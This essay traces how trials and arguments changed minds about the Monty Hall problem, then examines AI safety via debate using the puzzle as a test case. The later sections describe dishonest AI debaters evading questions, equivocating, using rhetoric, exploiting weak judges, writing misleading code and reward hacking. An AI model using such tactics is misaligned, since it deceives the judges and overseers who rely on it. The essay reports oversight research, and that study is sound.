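A correct trial shows that switching wins two games in three, but not why. Pat Gross, who taught eighth grade in Missouri, wrote to vos Savant that the classes' trial "definitely does work", though Gross did not understand how to set up an equation for it. Vázsonyi wrote in *About Erdos* that an Excel simulation convinced Erdős that switching was right. A few days later, the mathematician Ron Graham gave him the explanation he had been demanding. Vázsonyi was puzzled that people cared so much about the reason. He wrote that plenty of them know that a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 feet has a longest side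 of 5 feet, and none of them are upset that they can't prove it.

Playing the game with cards can show why switching wins as well as how often, particularly to the person playing the host. Once the contestant has pointed to a card, the host is left with the other two. In two games out of three, one of them is the ace, so he must turn over the other card and leave the ace face down. He can choose which card to turn over only when the contestant has already picked the ace. After a few deals, the host can tell whether switching will win before he turns anything over, because it depends only on whether he has the ace.

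Adams's example with a full pack and the ace of spades makes this plainer. The contestant takes one card, and the host searches the other 51 for the ace, nearly always finds it, and turns over the other 50. Anyone who has done the searching will probably see that the host's last card is more likely to be the ace than the contestant's. The host also notices the difference between looking for the ace and turning over cards without looking, which most of the doubtful readers who wrote to Adams ignored.

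Writing a program can teach the same lesson, since the programmer also has to decide what the host does in each case, but running someone else's program does not. Mallinckrodt recalled that he found the answer hard to believe when he first heard of the problem, so he began to write a simulation. He never finished it, because writing it "made it abundantly obvious what the answer would be ... and why."

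## Did the trials end the dispute?

Many people changed their minds in 1991, some of them because of a trial. But the evidence of how many is poor, and people who accepted the result often still couldn't say why it was right. The story is often told as one in which trials settled the argument, usually with Erdős as the great mathematician who held out until he watched a computer simulation of the game.

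### Vos Savant's count

In her July 1991 column, which d’Pug reprints, vos Savant reported how opinion stood among the people who had written to her.

| Who wrote | Favoured switching before | Favoured switching by July |
|---|---|---|
| People who played by hand, as she had described | Not given | Nearly 100% |
| People who programmed a computer | Not given | About 97% |
| General public, no trial | 8% | About 56% |
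| Academic institutions, no trial | 35% | About 71% |

Vos Savant made these counts from her own mail, she was a party to the dispute, and the letter writers were again self-selected. Without a figure for how many of the people who ran trials had disagreed with her beforehand, nobody can say how many the trials converted. Some may have agreed with her from the start, but others certainly changed their minds. John Witt, a teacher in Wisconsin, admitted doubting her until his fifth-grade class proved her right. Anabella Sousa, a high school student in New York, had thought she was crazy until a computer teacher encouraged the class to write a program.

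In the last two rows, the earlier figures come from letters that arrived by February and the later ones from a new batch, so they largely describe different people. Critics who had already told vos Savant she was wrong had little reason to write again, while readers convinced by her February column had a new reason to write. The percentages could therefore have risen without anyone changing their mind.

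A change in who chose to write is unlikely to explain the whole shift. The earlier letters from the public were 92 to 8 against switching, and by July they were 56 to 44 in favour. If opinion had stayed the same, supporters would have had to become about 15 times as likely to write, relative to critics. For letters from universities the factor is about 4.5, which is easier to believe.

These readers had not run trials themselves, and vos Savant had not yet published anyone else's results. They may have heard about trials from colleagues or children. Otherwise, her explanations in the December and February columns are the most likely reason they changed their minds. So if the two rows are evidence of persuasion at all, arguments probably account for much of it. The arguments did not persuade everyone, since 44% of the letters from the public and 29% of those from universities still did not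 favour switching.

Vos Savant mentioned one exception among the people who played by hand, an eighth-grade mathematics teacher who had data that clearly supported switching but who, vos Savant wrote, "simply refuses to believe it!" Luck was a poor explanation for the data, because a typical class's 400 games are more than four billion times as likely if switching wins 2/3 of the time as if it wins half the time. The teacher could still have suspected that the pupils had played the game wrongly.

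Alvarado thinks this kind of suspicion comes easily, even when unfounded, because trials and tables of cases both reach the answer by counting results, and the person counting can always wonder whether something is wrong with the way the results arose. His example is a table that treats unequal cases as equally likely, the mistake James Smith had made on sci.math. Someone who misses the mistake seems to have a proof of even odds that contradicts the pupils' data.

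### What convinced Erdős?

Everything known about Erdős's change of mind seems to come from Vázsonyi, who had a doctorate from Budapest and taught business students after 25 years in industry. His fullest account, in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist* (Vázsonyi, 1999), begins with his own difficulties.

Vázsonyi heard the puzzle from his daughter's father-in-law, Dick, on a walk along a beach. At first he thought switching made no difference. On the drive home he worked through a decision tree, a diagram with a branch for each thing that can happen, and found that switching won on two of its three branches. He checked this on paper and decided he was right, although the answer made no sense to him. Meanwhile, Dick and his son tried to play the game with index cards, but it was so tedious that they made no progress. Dick then looked up the answer. When Vázsonyi began explaining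 the tree, Dick told him to leave out the mathematics and "just tell me why."

Erdős visited Vázsonyi's home in 1995. During a conversation about decision making, Vázsonyi mentioned the problem and its answer, expecting to move on to something else. Erdős told him that the answer was impossible and that switching should make no difference. Vázsonyi brought up Bayes, showed him the decision tree he used with undergraduates, and reminded him that a probability can change over time. None of this convinced Erdős, who wanted a straightforward explanation without decision trees. Vázsonyi gave up and told him to put on his earphones and listen to his music. An hour later Erdős came back, irritated, and demanded to know why he should switch.

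As a last resort, Vázsonyi ran a simulation. The program showed each game in pictures, with a host who smiled when the contestant got a goat and cried when the contestant won the Cadillac, and it kept running totals of wins and losses. He then ran it 100,000 times without the pictures. Contestants who stayed lost about two-thirds of their games, and those who switched won about two-thirds.

Erdős may have trusted simulation more than the decision tree because he knew it well. His friend and collaborator Stanislaw Ulam had introduced it as the Monte Carlo method. But Erdős was only "reluctantly convinced" and objected that he still did not understand the reason. A few days later he telephoned Vázsonyi to say that Ron Graham had explained the reasoning and he now understood it. He repeated the explanation, but Vázsonyi couldn't follow it and didn't record it.

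Accounts differ on how far the simulation persuaded Erdős. Vázsonyi's shorter, undated account, *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, says simply that it convinced him. Mueser and Granberg, citing a biography of Erdős, report that he had difficulty understanding why switching was better even after he had seen a simulation. Both can be true, because Erdős could have accepted that switching wins two games in three without seeing why. However, Vázsonyi was recalling the visit years later, and Erdős left no account of his own to compare with Vázsonyi's.

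Mosca, the physicist at the Naval Academy, had more success with an argument. By his own account, his written solution won over most of his colleagues in a day. Vos Savant did not print it, so nobody can tell whether it was clearer than Vázsonyi's tree. Still, a trial was not always necessary. Johanson's short argument had also converted Cecil Adams.

Vázsonyi later admitted that he had been in a similar position to Erdős. After he published a memoir in 2002, readers sent him questions and doubts about the puzzle, and they did not accept the decision tree as an explanation. In *Which Door has the Cadillac?* (2003), he wrote that after "a lot of soul searching" he realised he had no real insight into the problem and had just trusted the tree. In 1995, neither man could explain why the answer was right, although Vázsonyi believed the tree and Erdős had come to believe a simulation.

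His last attempt at a better explanation, probably the clearest, is close to Johanson's argument. The contestant brings a friend and always stays, while the friend always switches. Under the standard rules exactly one of them wins each game, so the friend wins the 2/3 of games that the contestant loses. Even so, he did not think searching for a non-mathematical explanation was useful. He thought understanding came from the right thought experiment, and that trees, verbal explanations and simulations could then strengthen it.

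### Playing the game many times

Psychologists and economists have tested the effect of experience more directly, by having people play the game repeatedly.

In 1995, Granberg and Brown studied how people play a single game and also had people play 50 rounds. Players switched more often as they went on, but levelled off after about 20 rounds at roughly two-thirds of the time. Few switched reliably. Granberg and Dorr repeated the exercise in 1998 and also found some learning, but according to Mueser and Granberg, many people in both experiments still stayed with their first door after many rounds.

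Two-thirds is a suspicious figure, because it is also how often switching wins. Psychologists use the term *probability matching* for choosing an option as often as it pays off. It is a poor strategy. A player who switches in two-thirds of the games, with no way of knowing which ones, wins

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9

of them, or about 56%. Always switching wins 67%. The player gives up about 11 cars in every 100 games, perhaps in the hope of finding a pattern that would win every time.

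The economist Daniel Friedman was more optimistic. In 1998 he argued that staying was a "pseudo-anomaly", a temporary behaviour in an unfamiliar setting, and conjectured that people would eventually behave rationally given enough chances to learn.

Later experiments have given Friedman only partial support. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 26 articles published between 2000 and early 2018. In most of the experiments with repeated rounds, people switched more as they gained experience, but in none of them did people end up switching every time. One experiment had 21 students play 360 rounds each, and another let 15 students play up to 500 rounds in an hour. Friedman could reply that even these experiments were too short.

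The review also cautions that group averages don't show how individuals behaved. If a group switches two-thirds of the time, each member might be matching probabilities, or two-thirds of the members might always switch while the rest never do. Several of the articles do not report individual results in enough detail to tell which happened.

In experiments that Herbranson and Schroeder reported in 2010, pigeons learned to play the game optimally. The birds played for food in a chamber, with three keys serving as the doors. For comparison, 12 students each played 200 rounds on a computer, with squares for the doors, and they switched significantly less often than the pigeons. The students seemed to estimate how often switching won and then switch about that often. The group was small, and pressing squares on a screen is not much like pecking for food. Still, each student played as many rounds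 as vos Savant had asked each class to play with switching.

Herbranson later suggested that people may be under an illusion of control. The first choice has no effect on the chance of winning, but people make it deliberately and may therefore think it matters. A pigeon can learn which action brings food without believing anything about its first peck.

### Why a class might learn more than a player

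The people who played vos Savant's trial by hand were nearly unanimous, while hundreds of rounds in the laboratory leave many people unconvinced. Self-selection probably accounts for some of the difference, and the design of her trial may account for some of the rest.

A player in the laboratory usually chooses freely in each round and has to keep track of a long string of wins and losses, which is hard. In two experiments by Petrocelli and Harris, a total of 112 students played 60 rounds each and then estimated how often they had won and lost with each strategy. Most overestimated how often they had switched and lost, and dwelling on those losses encouraged them to stay in the next round. The vos Savant trial prevented these memory errors because the pupils kept to one strategy at a time and wrote down the totals.

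An experiment described by Saenen and colleagues supports this explanation. Sixty-eight students played 80 rounds with cards and got updated feedback after each one. The feedback was in counts or percentages, with or without separate results for switching and staying. Switching increased most among students who saw separate counts for the two strategies, much like those on a class's chart.

Talking may help too. Slembeck and Tyran had 93 students play 40 rounds, either alone or in groups of three who could discuss the game. They paid some for their own results and others for how well they did compared with their rivals. Students switched most when they could talk and also had rivals to beat. Conditions in Mosca's department were similar, since people there were arguing with a free dinner at stake.

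People can also be shown the advantage of switching without many rounds. In *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly*, James, Friedman and colleagues (2018) had 77 people make 30 decisions each in new variants of the game. Some variants automatically merged the probabilities that players would otherwise have to combine, which raised the share of rational choices from around 40% to over 80%. The result suggests that people struggle mainly with combining the probabilities, and that most of their reluctance to switch disappears when this is done for them.

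### Switching without knowing the odds

Most people who learn to switch do not learn the probability of winning. In five of the articles that Saenen and colleagues reviewed, researchers had people play repeatedly and also asked them what the probability was. Switching generally became more common, but correct probabilities remained rare. Very few of the 68 students with the running feedback gave 1/3 and 2/3, even though some of them had counts in front of them showing that switching won about twice as often as staying. The eighth-grade teacher who would not believe the data was less unusual than vos Savant's column suggested.

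People may also fail to apply what they learn from playing one version of the problem to another. In an experiment with people, capuchin monkeys and rhesus monkeys, all three species quickly learned to switch in a computer game. When the people then read the ordinary question about doors and a host, they went back to staying.

Giving the correct probabilities is only a partial sign of understanding because, as Saenen and colleagues point out, someone may know that the chances are 1/3 and 2/3 without knowing what causes the difference. A better test is to change the host's rule and see whether the person's answer changes. Many supporters of switching might fail this test. According to Mueser and Granberg, their most common explanation, in print as well as in experiments, is that the host was always going to reveal a goat, so seeing one is irrelevant and the first door keeps its 1/3. That works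 under the standard rules, but a person who has learned only that "the first door keeps its 1/3" will wrongly say the same about a host who doesn't know where the car is.

Teaching people the structure of the problem has worked better than repetition, at least in the short term. Burns and Wieth gave some of their 280 students practice problems that work like the game show but have a more familiar setting. In one, a person bets on one of three boxers, the other two fight each other, and the person may then move the bet to the winner. People can easily see that winning the fight is evidence of strength, which the boxer who sat out has not given. Students who practised on such problems and received explanations were more likely to switch on the standard version and to give the right probability.

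Krauss and Wang also tested training. None of their students could give a correct mathematical solution at the start. Those who were then taught the solution with counts, or with a diagram of the car's possible positions, did better than a control group on two new problems, the three prisoners and a four-door game. This is consistent with understanding, because playing the three-door game does not show how often switching wins with four doors.

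Tubau and Alonso had pairs of students play the game against each other with cards, one as the host and one as the contestant. The students switched more often than people who answered the standard question. This fits the idea that playing the host helps people see why switching wins.

### What people went on arguing about

People who studied the problem stopped disputing the number. Even the statisticians who attacked vos Savant's proof agreed that the contestant should switch. According to Mueser and Granberg, academic journals and the popular press had published more than 40 papers about the problem between her first column and 1999.

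Much of this writing concerned the wording of the problem. In July 1991 vos Savant reported that a very small percentage of readers blamed the furor on people not realising that the host opens a losing door on purpose. She replied that these readers had not seen her mail, and that the great majority understood the conditions perfectly. Two weeks later The New York Times reported that Hall had exploited a flaw in her wording. More trials could not have resolved this disagreement, because each trial has to assume a rule for how the host behaves.

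The argument about the proper proof also continued, and Gill was still disputing the usual one nearly twenty years after the trials.

Simulation can help somewhat with proofs if it is run under the right rules. According to a popular argument, the two unchosen doors have a 2/3 chance between them, so when one turns out to have a goat, the other must have the whole 2/3. This argument doesn't use the fact that the host knows where the car is, so it should apply equally well to an ignorant host. A simulation of that host, counting only the games in which he reveals a goat, gives 1/2, so the argument is missing a step. A million games under the standard rules would not reveal this, because there the argument gives the correct number.

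People still give the even-odds answer. Vázsonyi compared the correct answer to the idea that the earth moves around the sun, which once seemed to go against common sense but which people now accept without argument. But children learn about the earth and the sun before they have a firm opinion, while most people meet the Monty Hall problem as adults and answer it before anyone explains it. In 2024, none of Wilcox's untrained participants gave the correct chances.

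## What would happen if two AI systems argued this question before a judge?

Many Parade readers had to choose between a columnist and a crowd of professors without being able to check the mathematics themselves. AI debate deliberately puts a judge in a similar position. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them.

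### How AI debate works

Developers often train an AI model by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding the ones they prefer. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. After that, the training rewards answers that only look right. Irving and colleagues suggested having a second system point out the flaws:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each system states its answer.
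3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most that was true and useful.
5. The winner gets a reward at the loser's expense.

Training on these rewards pushes each system to win more often. The two can be copies of one model that improves by debating itself, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves. Because judges' time is expensive, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and decide most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

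The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, and training on the verdicts should produce honest systems. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They were hopeful because debaters can break down a large question until the judge can check what is left. Suppose a system gives the wrong number of primes below a million. Its opponent asks how many there are in each half of the range. If the two numbers add up to the wrong total, at least one is wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and splits it again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting the primes.

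Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could not see the picture, and two programs took turns revealing one pixel at a time to support their claims about the digit. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, it picked the honest program's answer 88.9% of the time.

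That judge had no prior opinion about the picture, and neither debater could lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues worried about human judges who already believe a false answer, since people tend to judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. They also noted that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and the Monty Hall problem presents both difficulties.

### The door puzzle as a debate

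If the question states the standard rules in full, the dishonest debater can argue in one sentence that two doors are closed and one has the car, so the chances are even. Most judges will already have thought of this. The honest debater has to explain the host's rule, why it makes the host twice as likely to open No. 3 when the car is behind No. 2 as when it is behind No. 1, and why that makes No. 2 the better door.

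In theory, the honest debater can win by showing the judge a false step in the other side's argument. But the dishonest debater can agree with everything the honest one says about the host. Most of Wilcox's untrained participants knew the chances for the host's choice of door and still answered that the odds were even. A judge like them would accept all the honest debater's facts and then vote for even odds. Breaking the question into pieces helps less here than it does with primes, because the judge goes wrong when combining the pieces.

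The honest debater might do better with Johanson's argument that someone who always stays wins only a third of the games. The dishonest debater could reply, as Sachs did in effect, that the chance that the first choice was right was 1/3 at the start and rose to 1/2 when the host opened a door. The honest debater would then point out that the host opens a door in every game, so by that reasoning staying would win half the games. The dishonest debater has no good answer, but might tell the judge to ignore other games and look at the two doors in this one.

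Judges would probably disagree about who had won. Johanson's argument persuaded Cecil Adams but not several of his readers.

A judge who usually votes for 1/2 would also do more harm in training than in a single debate. Irving and colleagues let each system choose its own answer instead of assigning opposing ones, because they don't want to train a system to deceive. Both systems may therefore choose the same answer. If 1/2 wins more often than 2/3, both will learn to say 1/2, and the judge will no longer hear anyone argue for 2/3, the correct answer.

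### Debates about physics

*Writeup*, published in 2020 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what went wrong in debates on other short, counterintuitive questions. The team did the work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

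Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. Often they broke the problem down incorrectly and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The even-odds argument works the same way. Two doors are closed and one of them has the car, so an honest debater looking for a false statement may not find one.

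The team then had the debaters narrow their dispute, round by round, to a single small claim for the judge to decide. Dishonest debaters responded by using ambiguous phrases and switching between their meanings. In the door puzzle, a dishonest debater might say that opening No. 3 tells the contestant nothing about No. 1. This is true in the sense that No. 1 still has a 1/3 chance. But to argue for even odds, the debater needs it to mean that the contestant has learned nothing that favours one closed door over the other, which is false.

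The team's remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know how the argument has gone since, and show the judge its answers. Human debaters had to approximate this with special rules. In the door puzzle, the honest debater could ask whether the chance that the car is behind No. 1 changes when the host opens No. 3. If the copy says it doesn't, No. 1 still has a 1/3 chance and No. 2 must have the other 2/3. If the copy says it does, it has contradicted the claim that opening No. 3 gives the contestant no information about No. 1.

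Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but that some dishonest strategy might still defeat it. Several of their questions also looked promising until the team tried to construct dishonest arguments and found a reasonable case for a different answer, because the question left something out. Parade's version of the game-show question would have had the same problem.

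### Judges who start with the wrong answer

Two more recent studies used AI debaters and judges who already held beliefs about the subject. Both compared debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge hears no opponent.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could question. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

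Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, argued both sides. Across five experiments, the study used 507 human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. It also used weaker AI models as judges.

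| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | 85% → 90% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |

Debate helped the human judges in both studies and consultancy did not. In the COVID-19 study, consultants often swayed judges, whether they argued for the true answer or the false one. Judges who started out wrong switched to the correct answer in 75% of sessions in which the consultant argued for it. Judges who started out right gave up the correct answer in about half of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it. Debate made this harm rarer among judges with mainstream views, who went from right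 to wrong in 9% of all their debates, compared with 23% of their consultancies.

The sceptics improved by seven percentage points after debates and five after consultancies. They ended up 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. For the mainstream judges, the difference was 15.2 points. Debate therefore had its clearest advantage among people whose general views were already sound.

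In the study of science and technology, the judges who saw a debate happened to start ten points below those who heard a consultant, which gave them more room to improve. The debate judges finished only a little better than a coin toss. Combining several judges' verdicts helped. When groups voted after a debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, their accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

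Judges' initial confidence may matter a great deal in a debate over the door puzzle. Rahman and colleagues reported that judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it after a debate 62% of the time if their initial confidence was low, 50% if it was moderate, and 33% if it was above 70 on a scale of 100. Suppose nine in ten judges start out believing the odds are even, matching the share of vos Savant's correspondents who disagreed with her, and no judge who starts with the correct answer abandons it. At those rates, the honest debater would win about 65%, 55% or 40% of the debates.

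Barnes and colleagues argued that training favours honesty as long as the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. By this rough calculation, debate would teach the right answer to the door puzzle if the judges were unsure, and the wrong one if they were as confident as the professors. Claims about COVID-19 are not much like a probability puzzle, so the real rates for the door puzzle could be quite different.

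The results for AI judges are mixed. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, while the decline in Claude Sonnet 4's could have been due to chance. The accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. An instructed belief may not affect judgment as a person's conviction does, and the models might have been following the instruction instead of weighing the arguments.

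Earlier experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate beat consultancy on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the text, which gave the judge solid evidence. Carro and colleagues' review reports that when everyone has the same information, debate has not consistently beaten simply asking the judge. The door puzzle is one of these less favourable cases, because the judge can read all the rules and only has to reason correctly from them.

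The review also covers attempts to use debate for training, the method's original purpose. In one 2026 experiment, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its developers intended, than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

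### Winning by style

A dishonest debater could also try to win with rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 369 people, who each judged one debate about a detective story whose culprit was known. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Some debates were plain. In the others, either the honest or the dishonest side used one of four devices: emphasising favourable information early, adding length, arguing fallaciously or using jargon.

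The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). This may overstate their usual effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI models towards the side using it and none the other way. Estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was individually statistically significant.

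Judges were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). However, the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the two in which the honest side went first may just have been easier to solve.

These results show that verdicts partly depend on things unrelated to the truth, and training would reward both systems for learning to use them. They don't show that liars have the advantage, since an honest debater can use rhetoric too. For the door puzzle, the effect might even favour the correct answer, because the honest debater's case is longer and more technical, and the largest of the four estimates was for added length. But a judge swayed by length or jargon could be persuaded just as easily by a long, technical argument for even odds.

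### What AI models say about the puzzle now

So far, the judge's intuition has favoured even odds. An AI judge may have the opposite bias, because explanations of the 2/3 answer are now common in AI training data. A model can therefore recall the right answer without working it out. Researchers test for this by changing a familiar puzzle so that the familiar answer is wrong.

Several groups have done this with collections of famous puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes a test of eleven models on 25 logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered ones, often confidently repeating a solution that no longer applied. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that all the models tested did much worse on 97 puzzles after the researchers rewrote them to make the answers obvious.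 Models trained to reason at length had the same weakness. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell back on familiar solutions to puzzles and competition problems even when the question stated a different condition.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) included an altered version of the Monty Hall problem in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* They tested eight models, among them ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and ran every problem four times. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 standard textbook probability exercises but 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 84%.

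Their altered game, which Avena and colleagues also set out in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), has a car behind one door and a sheep behind each of the others. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a fortune to get it back, so the contestant wants that sheep rather than the car. The contestant can recognise this "golden sheep", but the host doesn't know it is special. He opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if there are two. He happens to reveal the ordinary sheep, then offers the switch.

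| First choice | Chance that the host shows the ordinary sheep | How to win the golden sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1 | Stay |
| Car | 1/2 | Switch |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 | Not possible in this game |

The three first choices are equally likely, so once the host has shown the ordinary sheep, the odds that the first choice was the golden sheep rather than the car are 1 : 1/2. Staying therefore wins with probability 2/3. The host's behavior and the arithmetic are the same as under the standard rules, but a contestant who wants the golden sheep should stay.

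Several models said to switch, which is wrong for this altered puzzle but is the answer that made vos Savant famous. The most likely explanation is that they recognised the game and repeated its usual solution. Avena and colleagues did not report how many models made the mistake, and a single altered puzzle can't show how common it is. The models also date from before mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

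No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to keep the car and the goats and change only the host's rule, for example by making him ignorant of where the car is. The closest is a worked example in *SAGE-32B* (2026), a report by the developers of the model of that name. A user describes a game with four doors in which the user picks Door 1 and the model, playing the host, opens Doors 2 and 3 to show goats. The user never says whether the model knew where the car was. In its reasoning, the model assumes that the host knows and must reveal goats, and concludes that switching wins with probability 3/4.

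That is the right answer to the question most people would mean. If whoever opened the doors did not know where the car was, the chance would be 1/2. The developers present the response as a success and describe 50/50 as the mistake other models make. The model assumed that the doors were opened by someone who knew where the car was, as vos Savant expected her readers to, but it did not say that its answer depended on this assumption.

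Suppose two AI systems debate a version of the game in which the host doesn't know where the car is and happens to reveal a goat. Switching then wins with probability 1/2, but the dishonest debater argues for 2/3. This debater can use vos Savant's table, the million doors and the story of the professors who were wrong. The honest debater has to persuade the judge that the usual answer doesn't apply because the host revealed the goat by chance. An AI judge that has learned the usual answer could be as hard to persuade as the professors were in 1990, and so could a person who knows the story but not the reason behind the answer.

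Avena and colleagues also tested how easily a wrong argument misleads a model by adding a user's opinion in favour of a wrong answer to each counterintuitive problem. Average accuracy fell by a relative 11% when the opinion gave only the wrong answer, 7% when it included a faulty justification the researchers had made up, and 34% when it included a wrong justification that another AI model had written in earlier tests. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. In a debate, an AI judge would face similar AI-written arguments from a dishonest debater, but it would also hear a reply.

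## Could the judge of an AI debate settle it by running a trial?

In most of the debates described so far, the judge decided by reading. Vos Savant suggested that her doubtful readers play the game and count the wins. A judge with a computer could do this in seconds. But someone has to write the program, and a debater rewarded for winning could write one that prints the wrong answer.

### Who runs the code

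*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a set of 2024 slides by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, explains AI debate with an invented exchange. One system claims it can reverse the "one way" hash function that Bitcoin relies on, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. The other says this is a lie. They argue about "centriphylation", a made-up technique that means nothing to the judge.

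Then the doubter claims, in a form the judge can check, that the algorithm will either fail to finish within an hour or fail on at least one of the inputs in an attached file. The first system attaches its code, the code doesn't work, and the doubter wins. The judge never has to understand the technique, and the program's author doesn't choose the tests.

Samuel Bowman planned something similar for human judges. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he described debaters who back up each factual claim with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. If neither side has given fully satisfactory evidence, the judge should answer 50-50, even if one side argued much better. Bowman would accept many unresolved debates as long as the resolved ones came out right. In the experiments he reported, however, the debaters quoted a story as evidence,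 and nobody ran code.

Later debate experiments have given the judge no tools. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debaters and consultants, but not the judge, a calculator for 100 grade-school maths problems. The aim was to widen the ability gap between them and the judge, to represent the gap between a superhuman AI system and its supervisor. The calculator therefore made the debaters harder to check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's instructions state that nobody has access to code execution, search or a calculator.

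AI judges that do have tools mostly work without debaters. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had AI judges choose the better of two responses. The judge first decided whether web search or running code would help, then used the tool and weighed the results. The tools often helped, but not always. On long factual answers, web search raised one judge's agreement with the known correct choice from 63% to 81%, but another judge with a more detailed prompt only improved from 78% to 80%. The ordinary code tool also worked poorly on mathematics in early tests, so Findeis and colleagues built a separate tool for it.

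*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed many judges of this kind and also found uneven gains. The argument for them is that the text a judge reads often leaves out what a program does when it runs, and careful reading can't supply what is missing.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging 120 attempts by AI systems to complete tasks in desktop software. A program that checked the software's final state agreed with human reviewers on 113 attempts, while an AI judge that worked from the record of actions and screenshots agreed on 95. Some mistakes were too small to see easily, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

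None of these experiments has two debaters argue opposing sides before a judge who runs code. Evidence on whether that setup would work has to come from debates about code and from judges who run code without a debate.

### Judges who check and judges who don't

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) describes an experiment in which judges had to work out by reading what a program would do. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the experiment included a version called consultancy, in which the judge heard only the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 grid-pattern puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A computer could check all the answers, so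 the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

The table shows the gain from debate in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last column gives how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done its own checking instead of repeating the speakers.

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
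|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
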